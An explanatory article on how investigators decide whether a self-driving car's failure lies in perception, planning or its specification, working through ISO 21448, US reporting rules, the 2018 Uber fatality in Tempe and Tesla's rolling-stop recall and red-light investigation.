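# How Autonomous Vehicle Investigations Decide Between Perception, Planning and Specification Failures

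## How a self-driving car makes decisions, and who investigates when it fails

A self-driving car can do all of the driving without a human. Engineers and regulators call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system, or ADS. Companies have tested these systems on American public roads for more than a decade, and some now sell rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

When a self-driving car crashes or breaks a traffic law, investigators have to determine why. The car may have failed to detect something, or it may have detected everything and still taken a bad path. It may also have done exactly what its designers told it to do, but the instructions were wrong. Each explanation calls for a different repair. A better detector will not help a car whose rules send it the wrong way, and a company that repairs the wrong thing leaves the car unsafe. Understanding how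 investigators choose between these explanations requires a rough knowledge of how the software works.

### From sensors to steering

Most automated driving systems work in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw measurements. Perception turns these into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, and tracks them over time. Prediction estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

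Planning usually has its own layers. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) describes a common division. Mission planning finds the route, a behaviour layer makes tactical decisions such as whether to change lanes, and motion planning produces a trajectory, which is a timed path that the vehicle can physically follow.

Errors in one stage of a self-driving system carry over into later stages. *DSDNet* (2020), a paper on a learned driving system, describes a planner that scores each possible trajectory against the scene and the predicted movements of other road users, weighting each prediction by its likelihood. If the prediction stage puts a pedestrian in the wrong place, a planner of this kind can steer at them even though its calculations are correct, and to a bystander the error looks like bad planning.

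The specification is what the designers told the system to do, and it affects every stage. They decide which kinds of object perception must recognise and what the system should assume about other road users. For example, *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) describes a top entry in a competition on the CARLA driving simulator. The entry's behaviour planner assumes that objects following the car, or moving toward it, will slow down, and that emergency vehicles driving toward it will speed up. These assumptions are fixed in code, and the first will be wrong whenever the driver behind does not brake.

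The designers also set the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may drive. If a car drives badly on flooded streets, its detector for standing water may be weak, or its designers may have been wrong to allow it to drive in heavy rain.

Some newer systems, including Tesla's, replace much of the chain with a neural network trained on examples of driving, which makes it harder to tell where one stage ends and the next begins.

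### What the planner minimises

Many planners receive their priorities as a cost function, a formula that gives every candidate trajectory a number. The planner generates a set of candidates, scores each one and passes the cheapest to the controller. *QuAD* (2024), a paper on learned planning, lists the hand-tuned costs of one such planner, and a simple version looks like this:

J(τ) = w₁·collision + w₂·headway + w₃·comfort + w₄·centreline + w₅·progress + w₆·speed + w₇·lane

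Here τ is a candidate trajectory and J(τ) is its total cost. Each w is a weight that sets how much its term counts relative to the others.

- Collision: a charge for hitting another road user, which a planner working with uncertain predictions can multiply by the estimated probability.
- Headway: a charge for following the vehicle in front too closely.
- Comfort: a charge for hard acceleration and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.
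- Centreline: a charge for drifting from the middle of the lane.
- Progress: a charge for covering less distance.
- Speed: a charge for exceeding the limit.
- Lane: a charge for leaving the lane's boundaries.

*Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* states, "A cost function encodes a system's preference". The weights on the function's terms determine most of that preference, and they are hard to set. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* reports setting them for the CARLA entry with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from demonstrations of driving to weights that would make those demonstrations the best choice. In such a system, engineers choose the terms, the examples and the method, but not the weights that decide a particular manoeuvre.

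A car's decision can depend on a single number, as in this invented example. A van blocks the car's lane and a cyclist is approaching in the oncoming lane. The car can stop behind the van or pull out around it. Stopping has a penalty of 22, made up of 20 for losing 20 metres of progress at a weight of 1 per metre and 2 for the discomfort of braking. Pulling out has a penalty of 8 for four seconds outside the lane at a weight of 2 per second, plus 1 for discomfort, plus 1,000 times the estimated probability of a collision.

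| Situation | Cost of stopping | Cost of pulling out | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist detected, collision probability 5% | 22 | 59 | Stops |
| Cyclist missed, probability estimated at 0.1% | 22 | 10 | Pulls out |
| Cyclist detected, but collision weight only 100 | 22 | 14 | Pulls out |
| Cyclist missed, but lane weight raised to 6 | 22 | 26 | Stops |

The car makes the same dangerous move in the second and third rows, so an investigator could not distinguish the two cases using video from the street. The investigator would need the car's internal records: the object list, the predictions and, ideally, the scores the planner gave to the options it rejected.

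### A fault, a limit or a wrong design

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define the car industry's terms for these differences. The older, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, including random hardware failures, such as a camera that stops working mid-journey, and systematic faults, such as a programming error that makes the software depart from its design. The standard covers departures from the intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe.

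That leaves out a car in which nothing has broken. ISO (2022) addressed the gap with ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", usually shortened to SOTIF. It covers two kinds of functional insufficiency:

- A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples are limited computing performance, a sensor with limited range and limited actuation, such as steering that cannot turn sharply enough.
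- An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of cruise control whose specified following distance is incomplete, so that the car follows too closely. Another is a road sign so uncommon that the specification omits it, which leaves the system unable to process it.

Either kind of insufficiency does harm only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the inaccurate classifier, and the trigger is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) likewise treats glare, weather and unusual road users as external factors that trigger an existing weakness. An investigator who attributes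 a failure only to low sun has therefore identified the trigger but not the insufficiency.

Perception and planning can each have both performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies both categories to a trajectory planner. A planner can hit a technical limit, for instance by running out of computing time before it finds the safe path. Perception can also be badly specified. If engineers specify a radar range of 80 metres for a road where stopping takes 120, the specification is wrong even if the radar meets it.

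A more awkward difficulty is that ISO defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, taking into account the "capability limitations" of the technology used. Suppose a company knows that its cars cannot read a certain sign and releases them anyway. The inability is technical, but the decision to release the cars despite it is part of the specification, so the company can truthfully describe a resulting crash either way. Much of the argument in real cases is about which description to put first.

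Engineers are also better equipped to look for performance insufficiencies than for insufficiencies of specification, which can arise because nobody knew what behaviour the road would require. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying the first kind but refers to no method for the second. A test team can measure a detector's error rate against labelled images, but it has no equivalent check for a rule that nobody thought to write. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a related problem in which an unforeseen event suddenly takes a car outside its operational design domain (ODD) and the car still needs an acceptably safe response.

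### Three counterfactual questions

Once investigators have ruled out a malfunction, they can use a counterfactual test to sort through the remaining possible causes. They imagine one part of the system working perfectly and ask whether the event would still have happened.

1. Would perfect perception and prediction have prevented the event?
2. If not, would a perfect planner pursuing the same objective have prevented it?
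3. If not, was the objective wrong?

The test separates the cases well enough in the example of the van and the cyclist. Where the car missed the cyclist, correct perception raises the cost of pulling out from 10 to 59 and the car stops, so the failure lies in perception. Where the collision weight was only 100, the car had detected the cyclist and found the lowest-cost option, so the objective was wrong, and better perception and search would change nothing. In a planning failure, stopping would have a lower cost, but the planner would never generate a stopping trajectory and would execute the best of a poor set of candidates.

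"Perfect" perception has to be defined carefully, however. *QuAD* describes a planner, used in training, that knows the true state and future plan of every road user. No car on a street will have that knowledge. If investigators assume it in hindsight, almost any collision becomes a perception failure, including one with a child who ran out from behind a parked truck. A fairer test assumes only what the car's sensors could have picked up and what the car was meant to recognise. But what it was meant to recognise is part of its specification, so the perception question partly overlaps with the specification question.

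The result of the test also depends on how long before impact it starts. If it starts one second before, there may be no trajectory that avoids the collision, and the three questions then identify no failure. If it starts ten seconds before, a lower approach speed might have been enough to avoid it. An investigator who reports only the final second can make a planning or specification failure look like bad luck.

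Investigators who ask the questions in order stop at the first yes, which favours perception as the answer, but if they ask each question separately, they can get more than one yes. In the last row of the table, for example, the car still fails to detect the cyclist, but a higher penalty for leaving the lane keeps it behind the van. Either better perception or a more cautious objective would have prevented the collision. ISO 21448 allows for a similar overlap with its term "multiple-point functional insufficiency", which means a weakness in one element that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses in others.

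A successful repair does not prove what caused the failure. If a company raises the lane weight and the collisions stop, the car may still have a blind spot for cyclists.

### Levels of automation

How much a crash can be blamed on the software depends on how much of the driving the software was supposed to do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

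| Level | The system | The human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and intervenes |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its ODD | Is a passenger there |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Is a passenger |

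The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) classifies Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 as driver assistance. A prototype counts as an ADS if the finished version is meant to be one, even with a safety operator in the driver's seat.

In a Level 2 crash, the driver is always another possible cause. ISO classifies falling asleep while supervising the system as "indirect misuse", and treats a monitoring camera's failure to detect it as an insufficiency in the camera. A Level 2 crash can therefore involve a perception failure, an inattentive driver, and a design that let the driver stop paying attention.

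### Who investigates

Four kinds of body look into these events in the United States, and they do not all set out to answer the same question.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates a small number of road crashes in depth. It publishes recommendations and a probable cause, which is its formal finding on why the accident happened. It cannot fine a company, order a recall or take away a permit, and recipients can decline its recommendations. Federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Companies take part in its investigations as parties and supply technical staff and data. This gives the NTSB access to engineering detail, but it depends on the companies for much of it.

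NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for safety defects across a whole population of vehicles. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff gather complaints, crash reports and the manufacturer's answers. If they still suspect a defect, they open an engineering analysis, with more testing and more detailed demands for data. The office can then close the matter or press for a recall, which NHTSA may order if the manufacturer refuses. After a recall, the office can open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate. In November 2026, federal regulators were similarly examining whether a Waymo software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Reports that the company's robotaxis were illegally passing stopped school buses had continued, and the inquiry covered nearly 2,900 vehicles.

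An investigation can begin without a crash. NHTSA opened an audit query on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA wanted to examine the technical data Tesla had relied on to certify that they met federal safety standards.

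For a recall, NHTSA has to establish that a defect poses an unreasonable risk, but not whether perception, planning or specification was at fault. The manufacturer writes the recall report, including the description of the defect and its cause, so the most detailed public account of why the software failed often comes from the company itself. The manufacturer must file the report within five working days of deciding that a defect exists.

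State regulators decide whether self-driving cars may operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and for driverless deployment. It can suspend a permit if it judges the vehicles an unreasonable risk to the public, without first determining the technical cause. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately licenses the passenger service.

Companies investigate first and know the most, because they hold the sensor recordings and the software. Only they can readily run the counterfactual test, which in practice means replaying the event in simulation with one component changed. They also have the most to lose from the result. A perception error on a rare object sounds like bad luck that engineers will fix, whereas a wrong objective raises the question of who approved it. Some companies publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that their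 system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and outsiders can compare these with what happened.

### What companies must report after a crash

NHTSA hears of many crashes through an order it first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and binds the manufacturers and operators that it names. They must report a crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash meets one of these conditions:

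- Within five days of learning of it: a death, someone taken to hospital, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment. For an ADS, a towed vehicle also counts.
- By the 15th of the following month, for an ADS only: other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the car struck another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved.

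Late or untruthful reporting can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Earlier versions of the reporting requirement gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it often followed up several days later anyway, and that most companies contacted the agency directly after noteworthy crashes.

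NHTSA confirmed in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) that it would keep the order in its current form while it plans a rule to make the requirements permanent. It counts 106 reporting companies and estimates about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year. NHTSA fairly describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism". Companies must report once there is an allegation, before anyone has verified the facts, and NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification because it would slow the reports down.

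The crash reports give little help in deciding whether perception, planning or specification failed. Their fields cover things like the vehicle, the road surface and what the car hit, and only the free-text narrative has room to describe what the software did. Companies may request confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative. An outsider trying to attribute a failure would want those three most. Nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone either, because, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns, companies do not have to say how many vehicles they run or how far they drive.

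The order also covers only crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses, citing the burden on industry. If a car runs a red light without crashing, the order does not require the company to report it, so NHTSA must learn of it from a complaint, a news story or its own inquiries.

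## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian detected but never expected

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an automated driving system, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, and her phone was streaming a television show. The investigation was the NTSB's first into a fatal crash involving a self-driving test vehicle, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

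The NTSB published the car's record of what it detected, how it classified the object and the path it predicted. Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor output, which investigators used to build a timeline. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists an Uber manager and a Volvo adviser as members of the group that did this work. Investigators could check the car's speed and motion against Volvo's recorders, but they had only Uber's data for the classifications and predictions.

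### The last 5.6 seconds

The table below combines that timeline with the more precise speeds in the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019). The software used the label "Other" for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
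| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Nothing |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | Nothing |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and the left lane | Nothing in response to her |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Nothing |
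| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator took the wheel |

The car first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but it did not slow down for her until the last fraction of a second, if at all. It had slowed earlier because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection.

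The software predicted an object's path partly from how it had classified the object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other," treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also used an object's earlier positions, which Uber called the tracking history. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using that history and treated the object as new.

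Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. A short run of her past positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them. When her label changed to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, the software had no history for the new object and predicted that it would stay where it was. By 3.9 seconds the label had held long enough for the software to predict movement, but it wrongly predicted that she would continue up the left lane, as a vehicle would. For about the next second, the label kept switching and the prediction switched with it. When the label changed to "bicycle", the software again predicted that she would stay still, then that she would continue up the left lane. None of these predicted paths crossed the car's path, so the planner did not brake.

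At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, but the software again classified her as an unknown, stationary object. It planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking toward, but that plan no longer worked 0.3 seconds later.

### What Uber designed the car to do

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, both there and elsewhere. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber also trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped out away from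 crosswalks.

Uber also restricted what the car could do in an emergency, which it defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required either of the following:

- braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g
- jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³)

When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but the car did not alert them when the second began. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

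If the hazard remained after one second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking harder would reduce the force of the impact.

The jerk limit was probably as important as the delay, although it received less attention. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left when its software detected the emergency. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph if Uber had removed the delay but kept both limits. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. Both estimates assume that the brakes responded instantly.

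The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that this was meant to reduce "erratic behavior". According to the final report, Uber restricted its own system's braking because of false alarms, but switched off Volvo's because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

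These choices left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber required operators to keep their hands near the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second employee had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave that job to the remaining operator, who had to look away from the road at times to use a tablet.

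### Was it perception, planning or specification?

On the first counterfactual question, perfect perception would probably have saved Herzberg. If the software had classified her as a pedestrian from the start, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, with several seconds left to brake. The NTSB says only that the software "might" have predicted such a path.

The headline of WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal Crash* (2019) is partly right. The software mislabelled the pedestrian every time, which was a performance insufficiency, since Uber had meant it to recognise pedestrians. But the sensors had detected her in time, and the software had roughly located her. Discarding her past positions whenever the label changed was a design choice. An object moving steadily across a road is a hazard whether it is classified as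 a bicycle or as unknown. Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself, because the software would still have predicted that a "vehicle" would follow its lane, but the history would have given the prediction stage evidence against that assumption.

Another headline, *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (Beene and Levin, 2019), blamed the design. This is also incomplete, since the software could predict a jaywalker's path if it recognised the person. The NTSB's wording leaves some doubt about how the classification error and the design problem were related. In its account of the crash data, it attributes the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. In its analysis, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the wrong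 labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The published data do not show whether the lack of a crosswalk affected the label. If it did, the classification error came partly from the specification.

A better planner with the same instructions would have changed little. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner received predictions that showed no conflict. It then found a reasonable path around what it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds before impact, no braking plan within Uber's limits could have avoided Herzberg.

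Those limits were part of the specification. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing failures under ISO 21448, gives an inadequate braking level as an example of an insufficiency of specification. The paper was not written about this crash, but Uber's rule against braking to soften an impact fits that description well. Uber had a reason for the limits, because a car that brakes hard for obstacles that do not exist can cause a rear-end collision. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

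Volvo's simulations are the best evidence that late recognition did not have to be fatal. The company simulated how its standard emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It sometimes avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

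Volvo had a stake in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed that the NTSB gives for Volvo's pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a test track, where a real XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

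The crash therefore involved a perception failure, but Uber's design decisions contributed more to the outcome. They made the system's predictions depend on a stable label and left the car almost no way to respond once it detected the mistake.

### The operator as probable cause

The NTSB's formal finding was about something else. Its three board members agreed unanimously that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. They listed several contributing factors:

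- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- its ineffective oversight of operators
- its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, which is the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that rarely fails
- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing

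The board attributed the first three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The evidence of distraction is strong. Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction.

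The NTSB also applied a counterfactual test to the operator, using braking tests at the site and two starting points. The first was 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car detected Herzberg. An operator who saw her then could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds, but the car was still in a curve, where even attentive drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The second was 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of the curve and Herzberg would have been within an attentive driver's normal field of view. That left 1.9 seconds to start braking. The NTSB therefore estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, which would "likely" have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

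Critics objected that the finding placed too much weight on Vasquez. Jalopnik's *Uber Got Off Easy* pointed out that she was the only person mentioned in the probable cause statement. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, argues that the conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. The NTSB had explained that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and that Uber had put Vasquez in that position without effective safeguards. She had completed the same route 73 times. In Green's view, her inattention was a predictable result of Uber's test programme, so the cause lay with the people who designed it.

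Green suspects that the NTSB picked the human action closest in time to the crash. If so, it applied the rule inconsistently, because Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close. The NTSB listed her crossing only as a contributing factor and left the software's failure out of the causal statement entirely. This part of the criticism is persuasive, but Green is less convincing in claiming that looking at the road would have made no difference. That claim requires rejecting the NTSB's estimate of the time available. The estimate is uncertain, since an operator who has watched an uneventful road for weeks may react slowly, but the street was lit and nothing blocked the view.

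The NTSB's reason for leaving the software out of the probable cause must be inferred from its analysis. It expected a system under development to make mistakes, and thought the danger of those mistakes depended on the other layers of protection around the software, the last of which was the operator. In its findings, it therefore treated the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path as a risk that Uber did not manage adequately. The NTSB also states that it does not assign fault or blame.

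The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasized Uber's safety culture, describing the actions of both the software and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem", IndustryWeek reported. Later writers have sometimes mistaken his view for the formal finding. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), for instance, gives Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause.

The distinction had practical consequences outside the NTSB. Arizona prosecutors had already said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019). Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) questions whether she had enough support to bear moral responsibility for the crash, whatever her legal position.

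The probable cause is of little use for working out what was wrong with the software. It identifies a person who could have prevented the crash, and it would read the same if the car had never detected Herzberg. The technical attribution is in the timeline and the findings.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the design choices that the NTSB examined:

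- The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake to reduce the force of a crash it could not avoid.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority.

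Uber also put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

The NTSB asked Uber what difference its technical changes would have made, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away. According to Uber, the software then predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the collision.

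This shows that the sensors had collected enough information to save her, but not which repair mattered, because Uber tested all the changes together, along with other software updates. The new version recognised her early, so the simulation did not test whether keeping her past positions would have been enough when the label was wrong. It did not test the new emergency braking either, because the car had already begun to slow. To find out which repair mattered, Uber would have had to rerun the simulation with one change at a time, and the NTSB's reports contain no such comparison.

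Uber also told the NTSB that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms. But Uber had tested this only at up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe was travelling at about 44 mph.

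## Tesla: a rolling stop built as a feature, and red lights run by a learned system

In January 2022, Tesla recalled cars that it had built to roll through stop signs. Because the behavior was intended, investigators did not have to work out how much of it came from mistaken labels and how much from design, as they had for Uber's crash in Tempe.

The software was Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla was then testing with selected customers as "FSD (Beta)" and now calls "FSD (Supervised)". It steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets, but it is a Level 2 driver assistance system, so the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. Tesla's driverless taxi service counts as an ADS and has its own regulatory files, including NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which concerns a petition.

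### Seven conditions for not stopping

In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company estimated that all 53,822 recalled cars had the defect. A feature called "rolling stop" let them pass through an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Seven conditions had to hold:

1. The driver had enabled the feature in the FSD Beta settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
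3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. The car had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Even the 5.6 mph limit looks deliberate, since it is almost exactly 9 kilometres per hour.

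In the recall report's field for the cause of the defect, Tesla wrote that the feature "is designed to" let the car through without stopping, and listed the conditions. Only different instructions would have made the cars stop. Perfect perception would not have stopped them, because they rolled through when the software correctly found the intersection empty, and a better planner with the same instructions would have done the same.

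The case involves perception as well as specification, because three of the conditions depend on what the cameras detect. A car that failed to detect a cyclist would have rolled toward them. Requiring a full stop also protects people from perception errors, since it gives the cameras more time and leaves the car stationary if they have missed something, and Tesla removed some of that protection. Nothing suggests that anyone was hurt as a result, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes, injuries or field reports connected with the feature.

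Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear, Insurance Journal reported. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, including "intentional design choices that are unsafe". The feature also appeared to break state laws requiring a complete stop, but NHTSA based its case on the safety risk.

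The absence of crashes in the 15 months the feature had been available gives Musk's argument some support. But only a few thousand cars had FSD Beta until the end of September 2021, when Tesla began expanding the test to nearly 60,000. Tesla did not say how many rolling stops its cars had made, so nobody outside the company could judge how strong this evidence was. Since both sides agreed about what the software did, more data from the cars could have informed their dispute over what it should have done, but not settled it.

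Tesla released the feature on October 20, 2020. It discussed it with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on a recall the next day. The remedy was an over-the-air update that switched the feature off. Because the behaviour had a name, a setting and a first release number, Tesla could identify every affected car and remove it completely.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA had much less to go on when it opened investigation PE25012 on October 7, 2025. It had found 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic law with FSD engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) groups the reports by what the car allegedly did, and some reports fall into more than one group:

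| Alleged behaviour | Reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran or misread a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to turn the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

By December 3, the total had risen to 80: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Many of these are unverified allegations from owners.

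NHTSA defined the alleged defect as a response that may break traffic law, or a failure to adequately warn the driver of what the car was about to do. Because FSD is a driver-assistance system, the agency was especially concerned about manoeuvres too unexpected for the driver to supervise.

That definition does not depend on why a car ran a light, but NHTSA asked for the evidence needed to find out. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla to produce a timeline for every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Among other things, each timeline had to give:

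- how FSD classified the signal, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, and whether its reading conflicted with the map
- what the car showed the driver
- what movement FSD planned, and whether it indicated that plan
- any warnings, and the driver's use of the steering, brake and accelerator

Someone with these records could separate failures that look identical from the street. The combinations below are illustrative:

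| FSD's reading of a red light | On the screen | FSD's plan | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Go | Perception |
| Red, but it follows the next lane's green light | Green | Go | Matching lights to lanes, possibly from bad map data |
| Red | Red | Go | Planning or specification |
| Red | Red | Stop | Control fault, or the driver pressed the accelerator |

A driver who sees a green light on the screen while the real one is red has at least some warning. In the third row, the display is correct and may reassure the driver just before the car moves off. NHTSA asked Tesla specifically about conflicts between what the system indicates and what it plans to do.

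Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned from the Maryland Transportation Authority and State Police that the problem there might be repeatable. Repeated failures in one place suggest that something about the site, such as the position of its lights or its map data, was triggering a weakness in the software. NHTSA also noted that in at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to stop completely before entering the intersection. Such a car may have recognised the red light and later misread it, followed a signal meant for another lane, or stopped for some other reason.

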